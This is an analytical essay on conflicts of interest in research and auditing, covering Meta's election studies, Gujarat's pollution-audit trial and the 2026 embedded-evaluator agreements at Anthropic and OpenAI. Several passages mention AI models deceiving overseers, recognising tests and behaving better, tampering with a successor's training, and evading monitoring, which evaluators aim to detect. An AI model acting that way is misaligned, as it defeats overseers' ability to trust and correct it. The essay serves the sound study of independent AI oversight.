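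These results are informative about short changes during an election, when Wagner thought polarisation was least likely to fall, but they are much weaker evidence about the effects of using social media for years. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare a participant who leaves Facebook while everyone else stays to a non-smoker in an office full of smokers.

The same critics also see a double standard in Meta's research. In one election experiment, leaving Facebook appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6% (p = 0.015). The researchers had tested many outcomes, which makes flukes more likely, and the result was no longer significant after they corrected for this. Meta's own researchers had used looser standards when they reported benefits from its platforms. The correction was good practice and doesn't suggest that Meta interfered. But because the standards differed, readers of the research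 as a whole will see benefits more easily than harms.

### Wagner's verdict

Wagner attended more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He concluded in his 2023 *Science* article, "Independence by Permission", that the studies were rigorous and trustworthy but should not be a model for other partnerships, because the academics were independent only as far as Meta allowed.

For example, some academics wanted to invent new features and test whether they reduced polarisation. Meta refused, so the team could study only changes such as showing posts in chronological order or asking people to leave the platform. This ruled out research that might have identified a better design for Facebook.

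Another team asked for data on who followed whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After *Science* accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that network data would have been possible, and that a different team on the project was using another kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether the earlier answer had been a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer what they knew. An outsider who doesn't know what data a company has can easily ask the wrong question.

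Meta's researchers also encouraged the academics to finish the feed experiments first. They had expected these to show the smallest effects, as Wagner says in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*. The academics had their own reasons to agree, because the experiments were quicker to analyse and more likely to get into a leading journal, but the first headlines still suited Meta.

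The academics had no control over how Meta publicised the results. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed the academics' "full operational and intellectual independence". Nick Clegg, a senior executive, said the papers added to research that found little evidence that Meta's platforms alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to this interpretation, and Wagner agreed that some of Clegg's claims went beyond the findings. Stroud and Tucker did persuade Meta not to release the statement before the papers.

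### The temporary changes to Facebook's feed

One of the experiments, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020, compared Facebook's usual algorithmically ranked feed with a chronological one. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which made the algorithm appear to protect users from misinformation.

But Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment. It made 63 emergency changes around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud, and the paper did not report them. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues used a different set of Facebook data to estimate the effect and found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election.

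As a rough estimate, suppose the emergency changes caused the entire fall, began on 3 November and affected only the ranked feed. Without them, the ranked feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less. The algorithm would still have helped, but by less than the paper suggested. The true figure could be higher or lower, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and nobody outside Meta knows when most of the changes took effect.

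The original authors published a reply. They had already acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That was a fair warning about other algorithms, but readers could not learn from it that the algorithm in the experiment had changed halfway through.

It is less clear who should have raised the problem. According to Courthouse News, Wagner told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta told the editor that it had been forthcoming. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call the measures secret, which seems too strong, although most of the details remain unpublished. They also compare the measures to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. The comparison describes the effect on the results well, but Meta had an obvious reason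 to act after a disputed election, and there is no evidence that it acted to influence the study. Preregistration could not have prevented the problem, because it bound the academics but not the engineers who ran Facebook.

The critics also depended on Meta for their data. Bagchi and colleagues say that Meta had no part in their study, but Meta has not updated the dataset since 2022, so nobody can use it to check later changes. Outsiders also have little chance of noticing errors in the data a company supplies. Researchers had already published several papers using Social Science One's data when they learned that it left out nearly half of the users whose political preferences Facebook had identified. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found no sign that the omission was deliberate.

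### When an AI company holds the only copy

The alcohol companies could influence the trial before the firewall began, while Meta controlled access to the evidence throughout its project. Control of access is the more serious problem if an AI company holds the only copy of the evidence. Other researchers can correct a badly designed alcohol trial by running a better one without a brewer's permission, as the Spanish team may do, but they can't repeat a test on an unreleased AI model unless the company lets them.

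A company that controls access to data also has influence over a study's design, even if it never discusses the design with the researchers. In another project, Meta is giving four outside laboratories data about teenage users but not the posts those users saw. Meta's own researchers had found that posts close to the subject of eating disorders made up 10.5% of what teenagers with body image problems saw, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. The outside laboratories cannot make this comparison without the posts, however well they design their studies.

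Suppose academics study how often a company's unreleased AI model hides its mistakes. They refuse the company's money, preregister the study and control the text, but company staff run the tests. Halfway through, engineers who don't know about the study add a filter that blocks suspicious answers. The model appears to become more honest, and the academics report this in good faith.

A contract could prevent some of these problems by requiring the company to keep the tested version unchanged, or to record every change to the model and its safeguards. It could also require the company to give the researchers a list of the data it holds, so they would not have to guess what to ask for. Somebody independent would still need enough access to check that the record and the list were complete.

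Early influence matters more when the evidence is public, as with downloadable AI models, or when the funder is a philanthropist who holds no data. A researcher might discuss a project for months with a donor who fears an AI catastrophe before she applies for a grant. By then, she may have learned which result the donor expects and chosen tests likely to produce it. A statement that the donor had no role in the research after the grant would not cover those months. She and the donor could instead publish the first proposal, the donor's comments on it and any changes she made before the money arrived.

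## Auditors paid from a common pool: the experiment in Gujarat

Nobody can know what the alcohol trial would have found, or what the academics would have written about Facebook if they had held the data themselves. Measuring how a financial tie affects findings requires similar cases with and without the tie, and a way to check who was right. Four economists had both in Gujarat, India, where they changed who hired and paid the pollution auditors at about half of 473 factories. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2013) reports the results.

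### How factories bought their audits

In 1995, farmers in Gujarat sued the state government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste and sewage into an irrigation canal. The High Court responded by requiring highly polluting factories to have their emissions audited, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief by 3ie, which helped to fund the experiment. An auditor visited each factory three times a year and sent a report to the factory and to the state's pollution regulator.

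Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors could lose their licences for filing false reports, and they could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row. But factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for leniency brought in customers. Factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) on average. A proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports too unreliable to use and gave them little more than a formal review.

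### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator and included every eligible factory they could identify around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 factories for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
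2. A central pool paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees ($900), whatever the report said. The researchers raised this money themselves.
3. Staff from engineering colleges re-measured a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. Auditors knew the odds, but nobody announced the visits.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

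Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-measured pollution at a sample of the factories under the old system. The auditors there had no warning, and the regulator never saw the results. The researchers could therefore compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both systems.

### Readings just under the limit

The legal limit for dust in chimney smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, 73% of the auditors' dust readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, and only 7% were above it.

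When the colleges repeated the measurements, only 19% of readings fell in the band just below the limit, and 59% were above it. If the bunching in the auditors' readings had an innocent cause, the colleges would also have found most factories slightly below the limit. This would be true if factories cleaned their smoke just enough to comply, to save money, or if officials had set the limit at a level most factories could just meet. The colleges also found more very clean chimneys than the auditors had reported. An auditor who measured honestly would have recorded those, whereas one who made up a number would find it easiest to choose something legal and unremarkable.

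The table compares the two systems for all pollutants together. The figures for the new system are calculated from the differences that Duflo and colleagues estimated.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| How far audited pollution fell below re-measured pollution | 0.30 standard deviations | about 0.09 |

The first row is the share of readings that auditors reported within the limit minus the share that the colleges found within it. Under the old system, the auditors reported about 84% within the limit and the colleges found 56%. The second row uses standard deviations, a measure of how widely readings vary, so that different pollutants can share one scale. For one common measure of water pollution, 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit.

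Some false reporting continued under the new system. 39% of the auditors' dust readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, readings were still 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system. The improvement therefore can't be explained by better auditors signing up for the new system.

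### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions again. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. The size of the overall effect depends on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the effect shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

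*Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction in "air and water pollutants". The journal article is safer to rely on because the result for air was weak.

More accurate audits changed the factories' conduct only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The factories that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

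### What the experiment could not separate

Factories got all the changes together, so the trial cannot show what the central pool would have done alone. Duflo and colleagues doubt that any one part would have worked well without the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, they could choose lenient ones even if the pool paid. Without re-measurement, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing numbers, or accept a bribe as well.

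The bonus for accuracy began a year after the other changes, so the timing gives some evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at factories under the new system, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more honest, but the researchers did not randomise it, so something else could have changed at the same time. The trial also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors.

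In a blog post, gulzar05 (2015) doubted that anyone needed a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than auditors chosen by the factory, and called the old system a straw man. Although the direction of the result was predictable, nobody could have predicted its size or been sure that factories would pollute less. The old system is also hardly a straw man, since the audited party hired the auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of.

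### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, also had to approve them and did not do so until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random and factories pay a fixed price, so the scheme no longer needs money from researchers.

Accounts of the re-measurement differ. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says the new guidelines required someone to double-check the auditors' work. But 3ie found that, as of 2019, officials were reading the reports themselves and nobody was re-measuring pollution on site. 3ie's account is more credible because 3ie helped fund the study and had a reason to exaggerate the study's influence, not play it down. Gujarat therefore adopted the parts that were easiest to put into software, and the trial does not show that those parts work without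 the rest.

Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar schemes but made no changes. J-PAL lists later trials of emissions trading and public pollution ratings by some of the same economists, but no second trial of the audit system.

India issued national rules on environmental audits in August 2025. Auditors are to be selected at random and may not audit projects with which they have financial, family or professional links, as Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* reports. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's findings take precedence. This could correct a dishonest audit, but it could also let an official overrule an honest one. Outsiders might not notice, because the rules don't require anyone to publish the audits, a weakness that Law and Other Things' *The Environment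 Audit Rules, 2025* criticises.

### Financial auditors after Enron

The United States tried to make financial auditors more independent without changing who pays them. After an accounting scandal brought down the energy company Enron in 2001, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created a nonprofit board that decides who may audit public companies, and investigates and fines auditors. It also restricted the other services that auditors can sell to companies they audit, since an auditor might overlook a problem in the accounts to keep profitable consulting work. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, wanted to require companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress required only the partners in charge of an audit to rotate, not the audit firm.

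It is hard to say how much these rules improved audits. They applied to the auditors of all public companies, so there is no comparison group like the 240 factories in Gujarat, and a company's true profit is harder to re-measure than dust in a chimney. Gujarat gives some indirect evidence about rotation. Its auditors already had to leave a factory after three years and could lose their licences for cheating, yet they misreported more than a quarter of readings. An auditor who must leave one client still needs another, which may also want a lenient auditor. A drawback of rotation is that each new auditor has to learn the client's books from the beginning.

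Research on credit ratings comes closer to isolating the effect of who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Another study they cite found that, within a single agency, the team monitoring existing ratings judged complex debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. Neither study was an experiment, but both results are what we would expect if payment biased the ratings.

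### Which AI assessments could be measured twice

Most outside audits of algorithms resemble Gujarat's old system in that the audited company pays the auditor, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) favours letting a regulator choose the auditor or paying auditors from a central fund, as well as creating an oversight board like the one Congress set up after Enron.

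A regulator could copy the random assignment and the flat fee fairly easily, if it could find enough qualified auditors without ties to the companies. Re-measurement is harder to copy, because it works only if two honest people measuring the same thing would get about the same answer. The claims below are invented examples, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to re-test.

| Claim about an AI model | What a second team could do | What would remain uncertain |
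|---|---|---|
| It solves 40% of a fixed set of problems | Run the same version on the same problems | Whether the problems measure anything dangerous |
| It refuses 99% of requests for help with weapons | Send new requests of the same kinds | Whether a cleverer attacker would succeed |
| It deceives its overseers in 2% of simulated tasks | Repeat the simulation | Whether it would behave the same way in real use |
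| It cannot break into a well-defended network | Try again with better tools and more time | Whether a third team would succeed where two had failed |
| It has a 10% chance of contributing to a catastrophe by 2050 | Ask another expert | Which expert is right |

A second team could check the first three claims and catch an auditor who had misreported the result to please a company that wanted a reassuring number or a donor who wanted an alarming one. The fourth claim is easier to disprove than to confirm, because one successful attack refutes it, while a failed attack may only mean that the team was not good enough. The last claim has no equivalent of the colleges' measurements.

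Even in the easy cases, the second team must test the same version of the model, or an honest auditor could look dishonest. A difference between versions probably explains much of the gap between o3's two FrontierMath scores. The re-test should also be unannounced. Factories in Gujarat knew when the auditor would visit and could switch on their pollution-control equipment for the day. The second team could test a model through ordinary customer accounts without telling the company, but only once the model is on sale.

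The second team must also be unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. This is a particular problem if both use AI systems to do the testing, because systems built on the same underlying model may share its blind spots. If two auditors miss a fault with probabilities *p* and *q*, and their misses have a correlation of *ρ* (rho), then:

chance that both miss it = *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

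If two checkers each miss 10% of faults and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of faults will get past both. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% will. The colleges in Gujarat used the same methods as the auditors, so they could expose invented readings but not a flaw in the methods.

Regulators could look for bunching in AI assessments too, since a company has reason to want a score just below the level that would trigger stricter safeguards. But the researchers in Gujarat studied hundreds of factories, while the handful of frontier AI companies release too few models for a suspicious cluster to stand out, so regulators would need to re-test individual results.

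The trial is also less informative about sincere bias. Many of Gujarat's auditors were apparently inventing numbers, and they could stop as soon as honesty paid better. An AI expert who has come to believe a convenient forecast is already reporting it honestly. A bonus for accuracy could even make the expert's forecasts worse. If a fund rewarded experts for matching a second expert's estimate of the risk of catastrophe, their safest strategy would be to repeat the majority view. The fund could instead pay a flat fee for long-range forecasts and keep the bonuses for claims that someone can check within a year or two, such as which tests the next model will pass.

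## Independent evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, but each company chose its own and negotiated with them over what they could see and publish. In the Gujarat trial, by contrast, factories could not choose their auditors or decide what to pay them.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside the companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. A dangerous model could do harm while only the company's staff were using it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on how well the company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which testing the model alone can't show. And a model may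 recognise a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research evaluates AI models and was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to benefit if this argument was accepted. But the attack on Hugging Face in July supports the argument, because the problem arose long before OpenAI had a finished model for outsiders to test.

After that attack, OpenAI let in researchers from Redwood Research and from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies whether developers could lose control of their AI systems. According to a Reuters article in The Indian Express, the researchers planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted confidential information from their report, and the researchers changed its structure,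 emphasis and tone in response to the company's comments.

The researchers stood by their findings and said that the edits had otherwise removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that worry about deterring companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced what they wrote and cut. Such direct evidence that evaluators' need for access can affect their reports is rare.

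They were also short of time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He named METR as an example of such a team, in a pledge quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. He also wanted them to be able to publish their main findings without the company's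 editorial control. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and OpenAI said days later that assessors should have "editorial independence".

Six days after Amodei's essay, a group of evaluation organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 200 researchers eventually signed, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. They wanted five things:

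1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. The company should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on what they find.
2. Each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board.
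4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such a conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who assess similar risks, including private conversations with staff.

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes an agreement with Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consultancy Accenture, rather than with METR or another nonprofit. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. That much investment is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it could lose customers if its evaluators frightened them. Anthropic acknowledged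 that nobody had yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

Later that month, AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. Independent evaluation was one of its four measures, but the accord did not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies and the evaluators had to negotiate the details.

### The dispute over publication

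In October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had asked for much more control than their leaders' statements implied. Two people familiar with the talks said that as recently as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets or take them to a rival. One of the people said the talks had covered having company employees watch the evaluators work, and banning evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have softened.

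Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose that it had made major redactions.

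The companies disputed less of the story than their replies suggest. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval over some evaluators' reports, and OpenAI denied only that it wanted approval over the full text. Reuters did not name its sources, however, and if they were on the evaluators' side, they had a reason to publicise the companies' toughest demands during a negotiation. But Reuters also saw an existing contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, which makes the account more credible.

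Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence and signed the open letter, told Reuters that evaluators know they give something up in return for privileged access, whether or not anyone says so. A contract can give evaluators the final say over a report, but it can't easily stop them from worrying about whether the company will invite them back.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic published its terms on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings about risks, incidents and practices, but it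 can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content.

The team works separately from the rest of METR. Even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see its work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. The separation protects Anthropic's secrets and may keep researchers who want to preserve a friendly collaboration from softening a report. But it also prevents the colleagues best able to spot a mistake in the team's work from checking it.

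Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access:

- In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they can challenge publicly.
- In the third, they have the employee-like access that METR has, with similar publishing rights to the second.

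SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish afterwards. Trying out a new partner before showing it valuable secrets is reasonable. But an evaluator that wants to reach the next tier has a reason to be agreeable, because the company it is evaluating makes that decision. If companies promote only agreeable evaluators, those with the most freedom to publish will be the least likely to publish criticism.

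### OpenAI's terms

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces many of the terms.

Apollo has the most detailed agreement. Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months to test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that tough tests do not lead them to do so, that they have not tried it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for the reports' conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

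Apollo has a harder time publishing what employees tell it. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can report this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, perhaps from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but it also lets the company keep an accurate account out of the report.

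OpenAI also selects which employees Apollo can speak to, according to Mother Jones. This may matter more than the redactions. Suppose 3 of the 40 researchers who worked on a model know that its monitoring failed. An assessor who interviews 10 of the 40 at random has a 59% chance of meeting at least one who knows. If the company picks the 10, it can leave out all 3, and the assessor may never know to ask about the failure. Academics who studied Facebook had the same difficulty when they didn't know what data Meta held.

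METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October, for which METR wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

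Goodfire's role is the least like an independent assessment. It will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer, and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a possible future offer still gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

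The table compares the two most detailed agreements with what the open letter's signatories wanted.

| | Open letter | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | No pay that depends on findings | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies offices and equipment | Not reported; OpenAI supplies tools and computing power |
| Equity | Company must not own the evaluator | Evaluators should hold no shares in Anthropic | Not reported |
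| Access | Same as senior risk staff | Roughly the same as risk staff, with three exclusions | Selected models, data and staff |
| Editorial control | Evaluator | METR, with no veto for Anthropic | Apollo, with limits on using what employees said |
| Redaction | Time-limited, for specific reasons such as privacy and security | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, including evidence |
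| Right to report interference | Openness about access and terms; direct contact with the board | Can dispute redactions publicly | Can explain the effect of redactions and refusals |
| Duration | Not specified | "Ongoing", under Amodei's pledge | Four months |
| Who can end it | Protection from retaliation | Not reported | Not reported |

Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's agreements because the company signed them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's pledge. He is right, because access to selected staff and a single training run is much less than an employee in the same job would have. Mother Jones is harsher and says the arrangement is not truly independent. It discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase, so it may broaden them later.

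### METR's money and social ties

METR is the only evaluator that works inside both companies, so its independence is especially important. According to its website, METR is funded mainly by donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds, along with support from Britain's AI Security Institute and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has not accepted money from AI companies and refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. METR's *Featured Research* adds that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

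METR does accept free credits for the companies' models, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. It calls the amount significant but gives no value. Gyges estimates that the credits would be worth many millions of dollars if METR could sell them. They probably don't bias METR the way a fee for a good result would, but a company could withdraw them, and METR would then have to pay for access or do less research.

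METR names its donors but not how much they give, so readers can't tell how much it would lose if one of them stopped giving. METR told potential donors in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026, which gives some idea of the size of its budget. Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest an average of at least $200 million a year. If both kinds of evaluator survive, the commercial kind will have far more money.

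The conflict-of-interest policy also covers staff. METR commits to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Its staff should write down the full details of any conflict and how the person concerned contributed to the assessment, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This test is demanding, but METR itself decides whether its conflicts pass.

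One METR report, which Gyges quotes, discloses that some staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that METR works from Constellation, a research centre that hosts some AI company staff. Few journal declarations mention friendships. But the disclosure doesn't specify how many staff have such ties, how close the ties are, or whether those staff assess their friends' employers, so a reader can't apply METR's own test to it.

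### The case that METR is not independent enough

Gyges argues that METR would fail the standard accountants have to meet. An accountant would normally have a conflict after living with or dating someone at the company under audit. He also traces METR's early money to Coefficient Giving, which funded the organisation that METR grew out of. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, according to Gyges, METR received $10 million from a programme at RAND that Coefficient Giving had funded. He suspects that Coefficient Giving expected the money to reach METR but admits he can't prove it.

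Gyges has two further objections that would apply even if METR had no such ties. The first is that METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The six people now inside Anthropic are about a sixth of METR's staff, and they can watch only a small part of what the company does. The second is that METR has no legal power, so Anthropic could ask it to leave. Gyges wrote this a month before Anthropic published its terms. The right to publish without a veto answers part of his case, because METR could tell the public if Anthropic threw it out, but it doesn't answer his point that a bank can't throw out its regulator.

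Nothing in the article supports his most extreme charge, that Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors was a malicious lie. Anthropic later acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, and it seems more likely that Amodei overstated the similarity than that he set out to sabotage regulation.

Joe Bak-Coleman, who helped to write the earlier studies of industry influence on technology research, maps the links between AI companies, charities and members of the AI Evaluator Forum in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). In his account, billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move between all three. He asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell and a charity with similar links funded the inspectors. He used AI extensively to draw the map and asks readers to report errors, so its individual links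 need checking.

The comparison with oil has a weakness. An investor in BP would usually want inspectors to find nothing wrong, whereas some philanthropists with stakes in AI companies fund evaluators because they fear a catastrophe. A list of links doesn't show whether that fear outweighs their financial interest.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman also suspect different errors. Gyges fears that METR will go easy on its friends at Anthropic. Bak-Coleman describes the idea that AI is about to destroy humanity as a crank claim that has spread too far, so he has at least as much reason to fear that evaluators will exaggerate the risk as that they will understate it. The worry about exaggeration has some basis, since METR relies on donors and thinks humanity could lose control of AI.

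### What METR published about Anthropic

METR's defenders can cite its report of 5 November, which said that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public for the first time. METR based its conclusion on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The researchers believed that AI itself caused much of the acceleration. The work began before the embedded evaluators arrived and was separate from theirs, but it is the best available example of what deep access can produce.

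It is an imperfect test of METR's willingness to publish bad news. Rapid progress alarms people who worry about losing control of AI, but it may attract prospective investors in the company. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

A smaller finding is better evidence. In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes what METR found in the private version of the same report. The central estimate in that version was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was narrowly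 accurate but left out most of the doubt. No outsider could have known this without reading the private version, and METR reported it even though it depends on Anthropic for access.

Ajeya Cotra of METR went further. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her view that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" set out in its own safety policy. Someone anxious to please the company would be unlikely to say this.

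The same article contains some evidence against the suspicion of exaggeration. Mowshowitz writes that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Researchers who wanted to alarm people could still have convinced themselves of a high estimate, but that is less likely when the estimate contradicts their own forecasts. The estimate is also very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

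Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. McCandlish defended this in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what was causing the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would increase the risk.

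His argument is reasonable for technical methods but less convincing for the size of the speed-up, which METR had to report less precisely because of the redactions. A competitor would learn little from a narrower range around a number that is already public. Anthropic could also let a second evaluator, with different donors and friends, read the full evidence and publish whether it agreed. Readers still couldn't see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgment.

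### Whether anyone else could do the work

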